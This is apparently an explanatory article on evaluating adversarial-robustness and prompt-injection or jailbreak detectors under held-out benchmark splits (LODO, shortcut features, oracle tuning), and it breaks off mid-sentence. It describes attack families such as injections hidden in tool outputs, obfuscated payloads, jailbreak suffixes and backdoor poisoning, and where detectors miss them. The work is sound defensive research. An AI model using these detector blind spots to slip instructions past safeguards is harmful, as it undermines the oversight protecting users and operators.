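# Evaluating cross-domain generalisation of training-time defences on held-out benchmarks

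## Training-time defences and what it means to hold a benchmark out

A training-time defence is protection that a machine-learning system learns from data before deployment. The learning may change a model's weights, its training data, or a separate filter that screens what reaches the model. Developers usually train the defence on one dataset and test it on others, because attackers have no reason to stick to the training data and a model can do well on familiar data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

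Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this sort in *Robust CLIP*. They took CLIP, an OpenAI model that sorts pictures into any categories a user types in, and trained it further on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled with a thousand kinds of object. During this training they altered the photographs to fool the model and trained it to label them correctly, a method called TeCoA. They then attacked the model again with changes to test pictures that a viewer might notice only when paying close attention. The model still classified 44.3% of the attacked photographs correctly on ImageNet, but only 8.4% on Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell one model of car from another. The original CLIP scored 0.0% on both, so the extra training helped on cars, though far less than on ImageNet.

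ImageNet is the held-in benchmark here, meaning that its test data comes from the same source, task or attack family as the data the defence learned from. Stanford Cars is a held-out benchmark, meaning that its source, task or attack family did not appear in that data. The held-out gap is the defended model's held-in score minus its held-out score, here 35.9 percentage points. Any such gap arises from a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the test data. That term is very broad, and much of the trouble with these tests comes from using it without narrowing it.

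### Four kinds of defence

TeCoA produces an adversarially trained image encoder. An encoder turns an input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that later parts of the model use. Three other kinds of training-time defence mostly concern language models.

Trained attack detectors are separate classifiers that allow or block each input. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built one by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, in this case 4,212 prompts labelled benign or malicious. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and other people's text in one stream. An attacker puts an instruction in that text and hopes the model follows it. The injection is direct if the attacker types it in, and indirect if it is in a web page or document that the application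 later fetches.

Other developers fine-tune the language model itself to ignore injected instructions, as in StruQ and SecAlign. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines both methods. Developers can also fine-tune against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to bypass restrictions on the model's output, such as a refusal to help with a crime.

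Defences against harmful training data face an attacker who arrives earlier. In data poisoning, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define it, an adversary controls part of the data that a model learns from. The attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the finished model misbehave whenever it appears. Their taxonomy, which the US standards institute NIST published, also covers people who fine-tune a finished model in order to strip out its refusals. (So "training-time" describes when the defence learns. Image encoders, detectors and fine-tuned language models all meet their attackers after deployment.)

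For language models, the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants. It should be read alongside the refusal rate, the share of inputs that a model declines or a filter blocks, because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. In Akhi's test, for example, a public detector from the company deepset caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

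### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to make a model err. The modification must be limited, or the attacker could replace a picture of a car with a picture of a dog. A threat model sets this limit by stating what the attacker may change, and it also states how much the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) adds the attacker's goal. In the cars test, the goal was any wrong label, the attacker could see the whole model (a "white-box" attack), and each pixel value could move by at most 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers write that last limit as an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon = 4/255$. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still answers correctly after a specified attack.

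Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer on input $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that maximises the loss. The developer picks the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

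Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD shifts every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, moves the picture back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if the step took it outside, and repeats. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten such steps per picture. The outer problem is then ordinary training on the altered pictures instead of the originals.

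Mądry and colleagues present as a concrete guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network if the worst-case loss gets close to zero. This guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$ to inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, with the labels that come with $\mathcal{D}$. The objective does not reward the model for resisting a different attack or recognising a different kind of thing, so experiments are needed to establish whether adversarial training helps with either.

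Robust accuracy measured on any benchmark, including a held-out one, is an upper bound on the real figure, because an attack that fails may only have been weak. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make an image-and-text assistant produce a sentence of the attacker's choosing, attacks with 500 search steps succeeded much less often than attacks with 10,000. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and regard results against anything weaker as "of very limited utility".

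### How CLIP classifies pictures it has no training for

The cars test was possible at all because of the way CLIP works. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs and lowered it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction.)

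To classify a picture, the user writes a short prompt for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder $\psi$ turns each prompt $t_k$ into an embedding, the image encoder $\phi$ does the same for the picture $x$, and the answer is the class whose prompt lies closest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k}\; \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big)$$

Changing the task requires only a new list of class names. Accuracy on the new task is called zero-shot accuracy if the model received no training specific to that task. CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

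An attacker can fool this classifier by altering only the image, until its embedding is closer to a wrong prompt than to the right one. TeCoA retrains the image encoder to resist such attacks, but it trains only with the prompts for ImageNet's thousand classes, not with others such as the names of car models. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy that TeCoA loses on other datasets to this fixed set of prompts.

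### Three things a test can hold out

The main reason to hold data out is to detect shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If most malicious prompts in a training set contain the word "ignore", a detector can score very well by looking for that word. Test data with the same pattern will not reveal that the detector relies on this shortcut.

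The quirks a test removes depend on what it holds out, though. It can hold out the **input source** (where the pictures or prompts come from), the **task or label set** (what the model has to do with them), or the **attack**. In the min-max objective, these correspond to the inputs $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the labels $y$, and the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$.

The distinction between source and task came up when Radford and colleagues extended the term "zero-shot" to cover unseen datasets. In computer vision, it had usually meant recognising object categories absent from training. They noted that a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View has a recognisable task, reading street numbers, but CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures, has no obvious real-world task. They therefore considered a zero-shot score on CIFAR-10 to be mostly a test of distribution shift.

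*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests changes in the images separately from changes in the attack. Its "dataset shift" tests use new image collections or corruptions such as fog and blur, with the same classes and attack. Its "threat shift" tests use new attacks on the original images. Neither includes unseen classes. Which of two models generalises better can depend on the type of shift. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, the one with the highest held-in robust accuracy (70.7%) scored 44.4% on new images and 35.8% on new attacks. The model ranked seventieth on held-in data (53.8%) scored lower on new images (32.4%) but higher on new attacks (46.2%).

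It follows that a benchmark can be held out in one respect and held in in another, and most of them are.

| Test | Input source | Task or label set | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA on attacked Stanford Cars | Held out | Held out | Held in (same limit on pixel changes) |
| OODRobustBench, dataset shift | Held out | Held in | Held in |
| OODRobustBench, threat shift | Held in | Held in | Held out |
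| Akhi's detector on withheld attack types | Held in (same prompt generator) | Held in | Held out |
| Akhi's detector on deepset's public prompts | Held out | Held in | Not controlled |

Akhi's study shows how much the choice of held-out data can matter. Akhi kept three attack types out of the training set, including obfuscation, where the attacker encodes the malicious instruction or writes it backwards. The training and test prompts still came from one synthetic generator with the same twelve task templates. On deepset's hand-written dataset, the detector caught 22.2% of the injections.

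On those same prompts deepset's own detector caught 98.3%, having learned from the training half of the dataset. So "held out" describes a relation between a test and a particular model's training data, and the same file can be held in for one model and held out for its neighbour in the results table. (Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, or LODO, makes use of this by training on all datasets but one, testing on that one, and repeating for each dataset.)

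It is harder to tell whether a benchmark is held out when the training data is a large part of the internet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model adversarially from the start on web-scale data. It scored 88.0% on attacked Stanford Cars, where the TeCoA model scored 8.5% in their version of the test. They suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone overfits, which seems plausible, but their model also differs in size and in its captions, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A web crawl of that size also presumably contains many captioned photographs of cars. Stanford Cars may therefore still be a new source of images for this model, but naming cars under attack is probably not a new task.

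### The four numbers a comparison needs

Suppose a developer reports that a defended model answers 91% of inputs correctly under attacks it never trained on. The table below uses **invented** data to show why that figure is not enough.

| Invented figures: attacked inputs answered correctly | Held-in attacks | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 40% | 90% |
| Defended model | 85% | 91% |

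The defence added 45 points on the attacks it was trained on but only 1 point on the held-out attacks. The top row shows that the original model already resisted most of the held-out attacks, so nearly all of the defended model's 91% is due to the base model. Read alone, the bottom row would wrongly suggest that the defence works better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, because its held-out gap is negative (85 minus 91).

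A full comparison therefore needs four scores, one for each of the undefended and defended models on held-in and held-out data. Some real results are close to the invented case. On unattacked images from STL-10, a dataset of everyday objects, the defended encoders of Schlarmann and colleagues scored between 93.4% and 98.5%. These scores are high for a dataset outside the defence's training data, but all are below the 99.3% that the undefended CLIP scored.

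The cars case, filled in properly, needs the four numbers twice, once for clean and once for robust accuracy:

| TeCoA, trained and attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Defended, clean | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Defended, attacked | 44.3% | 8.4% |

The defence raised accuracy on attacked cars from zero to 8.4%. On clean images, it lowered accuracy on cars by 40 points while barely changing accuracy on ImageNet. Despite these opposite effects on cars, the held-out gap is almost the same in both cases, at 35.9 points on attacked images and 37.3 on clean ones.

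When the defence is a detector, there is no earlier version of it to compare with in the undefended row. The natural substitute is chance level, the accuracy that guessing, or always giving the same answer, would reach. Akhi's detector was right on 75.5% of the test with the withheld attack types, only 9.5 points above the 66.0% that calling every prompt malicious would have scored.

For fine-tuned language models, the undefended model's results are easy to get and just as necessary. Li and colleagues, in their work on StruQ and SecAlign, define one kind of failure as lower accuracy on harmless questions from unfamiliar topics than on those from familiar ones. They match the two groups for language complexity and type of task, but the unfamiliar topics could still happen to be harder for any model, defended or not. Only the original model's score on the same questions can rule that out, and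 that score must be high enough for a drop to be detectable. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their undefended Llama 3 and both defended versions all scored 0.0%, so accuracy can't show whether the defences did any harm.

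## Ways of splitting the data, from random rows to whole datasets

Detectors of malicious prompts are well suited to comparing ways of holding out data because the simplest ones train in minutes. A researcher can retrain the detector for every split and see how the score changes as the test data becomes less similar to the training data. Doing the same with an image encoder or a large language model would take far more computation.

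### Random rows

By default, researchers split the data randomly. They shuffle the prompts, set some aside for testing and train on the rest. Akhi did this with the DeBERTa detector described earlier, training on 90% of the training pool and testing on the other 10%. The detector classified every test prompt correctly in every training run. With the same settings, it scored 75.5% on the test with withheld attack types, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs.

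The generator reuses its task templates, so 70.1% of the rows held back in the random split shared their first 50 characters with a training row. Akhi suggests that this overlap may have contributed to the perfect score. It is probably not the whole explanation, since harmless and malicious prompts open with the same templates and the opening alone can't distinguish them. But a random shuffle can also put the same inserted attack lines in both the training and held-out rows, and those lines do reveal the label. Akhi's stricter split kept the attack types, attack lines, harmless instructions and documents used in training separate from those in the held-out rows.

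Leaks like this are common outside security too. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series such as sensor recordings, and found that in 41 of them the test set was not independent of the training set. Seventeen had exact copies in both sets, which in one case made up 37% of the test set. In the other 24, the training and test data shared sources. One of these is supposed to test whether a classifier recognises hand movements in new people, but recordings of all five participants appear in both sets. Removing duplicates would not fix that, because no two recordings are identical. The equivalent for prompts is a shared author or generator.

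Near-duplicates can also make a test much smaller than it looks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of jailbreak prompts that all make the same request and differ mainly in the suffix, a string the attacker appends to get past the model's refusal. A detector could do well on the entire set by recognising that one request. The paper's replacement set attaches the suffixes to 850 different requests.

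### Held-out attack types

Withholding an attack type removes its wording from the training data, but the average score depends heavily on which types the researcher withholds. In a repeat of the experiment, Akhi's detector caught 88.1% of the payload-splitting attacks, which cut an instruction in two and have the model rejoin it, but only 18.2% of the obfuscated attacks. Judging by the per-category results, about 245 of its roughly 300 errors were obfuscated prompts it missed. If Akhi had withheld payload splitting alone, the drop from 100% would presumably have looked small.

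Akhi then moved 24 examples of these two attack types into the training set. Combined accuracy on the remaining examples and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model gave a consistent gain. The detector also caught every attack in a further test whose encodings, lead-in phrases and variable names did not occur among the 24 examples, so it had not just memorised the added templates.

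On new kinds of encoding, the 24 examples raised detection of malicious prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the detector let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The detector had learned to treat encoded text as an attack, which would look like generalisation in a test that held out only attacks.

The same caution applies to a much better-looking result. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) looks for attempts to make a model reveal its developer's instructions. In a test that withheld each of four attack families in turn, it caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. The harmless prompts, however, came from a random split of one pool. A detector that had learned what this pool looks like, and flagged everything else, could have scored just as well. (It is also possible that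 the four families are alike enough for a detector to generalise between them honestly. The test can't separate these explanations.)

Splitting by application has a similar weakness. *AlignSentinel* (2026) divides the eight application domains of one benchmark into two groups, with coding and shopping in one, for example, and messaging and social media in the other. A detector trained on one group had error rates near zero on the other. The topics were new to the detector, but all the prompts came from the same benchmark, so the two groups could share the habits of the people or programs that wrote them.

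### Leave-one-dataset-out

The next step is to withhold everything from one source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, direct requests for harmful help, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary harmless text. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a near-identical one, leaving 17 to hold out.

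The detectors were linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in one such list by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a risk score. The language model does not change. Fomin trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5.

For a collection of datasets $\mathcal{D} = \{D_1, \dots, D_K\}$, LODO computes one score per dataset:

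$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

Here $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the detector trained on every dataset except $D_i$. The method comes from research on domain generalisation, the problem of training a model on several data sources so that it works on a new one.

Fomin's main metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the detector gives a random malicious prompt $x^+$ a higher risk score $s$ than a random harmless prompt $x^-$:

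$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold for blocking a prompt.

Fomin compared LODO with five-fold cross-validation, a random split that cuts the shuffled data into five parts and tests on each in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, a gap of 8.4 points. Six of the datasets provide official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997, so they were no stricter than a random split. Across the four models, the gap between cross-validation and LODO ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma to 16.5 on the smaller Qwen.

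The gaps for single datasets vary much more. For each dataset, the table compares accuracy on the official test set after training on the same source with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
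| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two smallest gaps, on safeguard and deepset, mean different things, because the probe did well on safeguard with or without training on it but rather poorly on deepset either way. The deepset test set also has only 116 prompts, so a gap of 2.5 points amounts to about three prompts. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences in any row deserve little weight.

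Results also differed between language models. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in tool outputs, the Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen detected none. Both probes had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation.

Fomin calculated the headline AUC by pooling scores from all 17 datasets, because 11 of them are entirely malicious or entirely harmless and AUC is undefined for a dataset with only one class. Under LODO, these scores come from 17 separately trained probes, which may not use the same scale, so part of the 8.4-point gap could reflect mismatched scales rather than a failure to tell attacks from harmless text. The scales did differ, since the best blocking threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But the probes also ranked examples poorly within some datasets. On BIPIA, which hides instructions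 in emails, code and tables, the AUC was only 0.655.

### What still leaks when a whole dataset is held out

Two datasets can contain much the same material under different names. Fomin tested for this by withholding whole attack categories, each made up of several datasets. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% under LODO to 44.6%. This category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular lists of requests that a model should refuse, and LODO had always kept one in the training data while testing on the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, accuracy was at most one percentage point lower than under LODO.

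However, datasets in the same category can differ widely in difficulty. Under LODO, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, so a result for "harmful requests" would depend mostly on which dataset the researcher used.

An audit by Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, gives a likely reason why the two lists help each other. Narendra compared each candidate dataset with all the others of its class, checking for shared runs of thirteen words and for close paraphrases, defined as prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The limit was 5% on each measure. AdvBench had little word-for-word overlap and would have passed a search for identical text, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase in another dataset. For HarmBench the figure was about 10%, and Narendra excluded both.

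Fomin kept both datasets but checked for exact copies, and found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had one in another dataset. LODO removes only one dataset at a time, so copies of test prompts can remain in the training data. Fomin expects that deleting them would widen the gap. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Gate AI evaluation removes duplicates across datasets before running its LODO tests.

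LODO also has a problem with single-class datasets. When the held-out dataset is entirely malicious, accuracy is just the share of attacks caught, so a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Narendra instead holds out one attack source and one harmless source together, for every possible pair, and measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs let through. A detector that flags everything then scores only 50%.

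Narendra's probes, which read the internal activations of four models built to screen prompts, scored between 77% and 84% on direct attacks and between 91% and 92% on indirect ones. In Fomin's results, indirect injection scored lowest, with 62.3% of prompts classified correctly. The two studies used different models and metrics, so the results do not clearly contradict each other. Narendra also trained the indirect-attack probes only on other indirect attacks, whereas Fomin trained on all kinds of attack together. A LODO score depends as much on the collection of datasets as on the detector.

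Fomin warns that LODO will make a detector look better than it would be in use if the datasets share a way of collecting or writing prompts. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the score could be too high or too low. Fomin also stresses that LODO tests a detector on fixed collections of prompts and does not measure its resistance to adaptive attackers.

### Do shortcuts explain the drop?

Single-class datasets make shortcuts easy to learn. Every Enron email in Fomin's collection is harmless and every mosscap prompt is malicious, so anything that identifies the source, such as an email header or a fixed system prompt about a secret password, also reveals the label. This shortcut always works in cross-validation because every source appears in training, but the probe has to rely on something else when it is tested on a source missing from training.

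Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The information needed for this shortcut is therefore available, but this does not show that the malicious-prompt detector relied on it.

To look inside the detector, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or email formatting. Fomin trained a detector on these features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets in training, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after retraining without dataset $D_i$, then its retention is

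$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector. Retraining without dataset A gives 1.9, without B gives 1.7, and without C gives 0.06. The ratios are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.03, and the retention is the lowest of them, 0.03. So nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from dataset C. (These weights are invented, but one of Fomin's features did have a retention of 3%, because its weight collapsed without jayavibhav.)

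Fomin labelled a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. This applied to 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B, or 28%, and to 44% on Gemma. The cut-off matters a good deal: on Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Most of the shortcuts traced back to single-class datasets. Six of the 14 fired at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple check of firing rates could have passed them as evidence of an attack. (Only one of the six would have passed a stricter check that asked for twice as often.)

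If dataset C holds the only examples of a real attack technique, a feature that detects the technique will also have low retention, because it loses its weight when C is removed. The metric can't distinguish such a feature from one that detects a formatting quirk, so "depends on one dataset" would be a safer label than "shortcut".

If the labelled shortcuts caused the LODO drop, removing them should help. Fomin removed all 14, and the AUC averaged over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information and take over. That is plausible, since the autoencoder has 131,072 features and the analysis covered only the top 50. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out shortcuts as the cause, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop.

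Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap between cross-validation and LODO either. On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, the gap was still 12.5 points.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies from domain generalisation, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO score (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset (domain-adversarial training) | +0.4, unstable between runs |
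| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switch off 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second row is the most informative. A "direction" here is a weighted combination of the model's internal numbers. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the loss of 1.75 points came from deleting the directions that identify the dataset. Those directions held 9.2% of the malicious-prompt detector's weight, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance. Deleting them raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points.

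Fomin concludes that the signals that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so a remedy that erases one damages the other. This makes sense for text, where the layout of a tool output both marks a prompt as coming from InjecAgent and is part of what an attack through a tool looks like. Reweighting has a different limitation. It changes how much each dataset counts but doesn't add any harmless tool outputs or malicious business emails. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better version of one of them might do more.

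### Choosing settings on the held-out data

Every detector has settings that researchers must choose, such as which layer to read, how long to train and where to put the blocking threshold. If a researcher tries twenty versions on the held-out data and reports the best score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data, even if none of the versions was trained on the held-out data. The best version may just suit that particular test set.

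In Fomin's results, reading layer 27 of Llama instead of layer 19 raises LODO accuracy from 71.6% to 82.3%. To compare four models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its LODO accuracy, so those LODO scores are probably a little too high and the gaps a little too small.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, treated this as a problem in its own right. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each divided into several domains (photographs, cartoons and sketches, for example), and always withheld one domain as the test. They chose settings in three ways:

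- by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains
- by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation among the training domains
- by accuracy on held-back data from the test domain itself, which they call the oracle method

The choice could make one method look better than another when there is no real difference between them. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the correct label in a way that changes between domains. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method designed to learn only patterns that hold in every domain.

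| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM appears to beat ordinary training by almost 12 points with oracle selection, but it has no advantage when settings are chosen on the training domains. None of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average across all seven collections, under any of the three selection rules.

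Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the oracle method as valid benchmarking, and they ask researchers to label such results and limit access to the test domain. The experiments in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still use the oracle method. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, includes oracle results with a warning that they leak information and may be optimistic.

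A known pattern in the test data makes the problem worse. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) studied VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Its designers made the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data, so that a model couldn't succeed by guessing the usual answer. But the answer frequencies in the test data were roughly the reverse of those in the training data. The benchmark also had no official validation set, and most researchers tuned their methods on the test set.

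Teney, Kafle and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the picture and drew its answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in their comparison scored 72.78%. On held-back data from the training distribution, the program scored 55.36%.

Tuning can lead a genuine model towards the same trick. The team trained one with a penalty for relying on the question alone, and varied the penalty's strength. The best setting scored 55.37% overall on the test set, compared with 51.15% for a weaker penalty, but all of the gain came from yes/no and counting questions. On the remaining questions, which are harder to guess, this setting was 1.8 points worse, and on data like the training set it was 5 points worse overall. The team cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.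 They advise testing the same trained model on both held-in and held-out data, which would have exposed the trick. The usual practice was to retrain on a more balanced dataset before measuring held-in accuracy, which hid it.

Choosing settings on held-in data avoids the leak but can discard the models that generalise best. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found real datasets on which models with higher held-in accuracy had lower held-out accuracy.

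One solution is to hold out data twice. Narendra sets aside an attack source and a harmless source for the final test, then repeats the leave-one-source-out procedure among the remaining sources to choose which layer to read, so the test sources don't affect that choice. Because a deployed detector would use only one layer, Narendra then averages these inner results over all the final tests to pick a single layer. This reintroduces a small leak, because the test source in one round is a training source in the others and so influences the choice of layer. The effect is probably minor, since there are only a few dozen layers to choose from.

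Double holding out needs several sources, and it isn't guaranteed to select a good model. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's image experiments, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy with leave-one-domain-out selection and 67.0% with selection on the training domains. About four-fifths of the gap came from Colored MNIST, where the relationship between colour and label changes across domains, so performance on one domain is a poor guide to performance on another.

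Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used a stricter split, keeping three held-out test sets out of every decision, including how to design features and where to set the threshold. The best detector still varied across the test sets. Fine-tuned language models led on a broad set of harmful requests, while a much simpler detector based on word frequencies was competitive on a set whose harmless prompts contain the vocabulary of attacks. Testing on only one of these sets would have produced a clear winner without showing that the result depended on the test set.

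Information from the held-out data can leak into the method even when nobody tunes a model on that data. Researchers may revise their rule for choosing settings after seeing how well it works there, and over several rounds the rule comes to fit the test. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) guards against this by fixing the selection rule before any training or testing on two further datasets.

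## Image models trained on ImageNet and attacked on other datasets

Adversarially training an image encoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers rarely retrain it for each held-out dataset, as LODO requires. Instead, they train once on ImageNet and then attack the model on a dozen or more other datasets.

### The protocol

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, posed the problem and proposed TeCoA as a solution. They reported an average improvement over CLIP of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Most later work has kept their design:

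1. Train CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs, usually leaving the text encoder as it was.
2. Freeze the image encoder.
3. For each other dataset, turn the class names into prompts and encode them.
4. Attack that dataset's test pictures, with full access to the model and the new prompts.
5. Report clean and robust accuracy for each dataset, and the average.

Researchers compute a new attack for each dataset, using that dataset's own classes. If a model has only learned not to confuse ImageNet's classes with each other, that does not improve its score on pictures of aircraft.

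Schlarmann and colleagues wrote several prompts per class and averaged their embeddings. They measured clean accuracy on all the test images but robust accuracy on only 1,000 per dataset, because the attacks take a lot of computation. With 1,000 images, each robust score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so a small difference on one dataset could be sampling error. They attacked the models with two refined versions of PGD, running each for 100 steps.

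### What TeCoA and FARE reward

TeCoA applies adversarial training to CLIP's own way of classifying. Let $z$ be the attacked version of a photograph whose correct class is $y$. The loss compares its embedding with the prompts for ImageNet's $K = 1{,}000$ classes:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))\big)}$$

The loss falls when the embedding moves towards the right prompt or away from the wrong ones. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, explains that the prompts are used because conventional adversarial training relies on numbered labels and ignores the text encoder. With that training, the image encoder would learn to classify ImageNet images, but its embeddings would drift away from the text embeddings, and CLIP could no longer classify by comparing the two.

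TeCoA preserves the link between images and text only for the ImageNet prompts it trains on. Suppose CLIP places images of two sports car models near the prompt "sports car", but far enough apart to distinguish them. The loss falls if training pulls both towards that prompt, and does not rise if they become indistinguishable, because no ImageNet prompt names either model.

Schlarmann and colleagues also point out that the loss doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so training can change it arbitrarily. This doesn't harm zero-shot classification, which doesn't depend on length either, but it can disrupt other systems that use the encoder.

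Their alternative, FARE, uses neither prompts nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and trains the new one to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original gave the clean picture:

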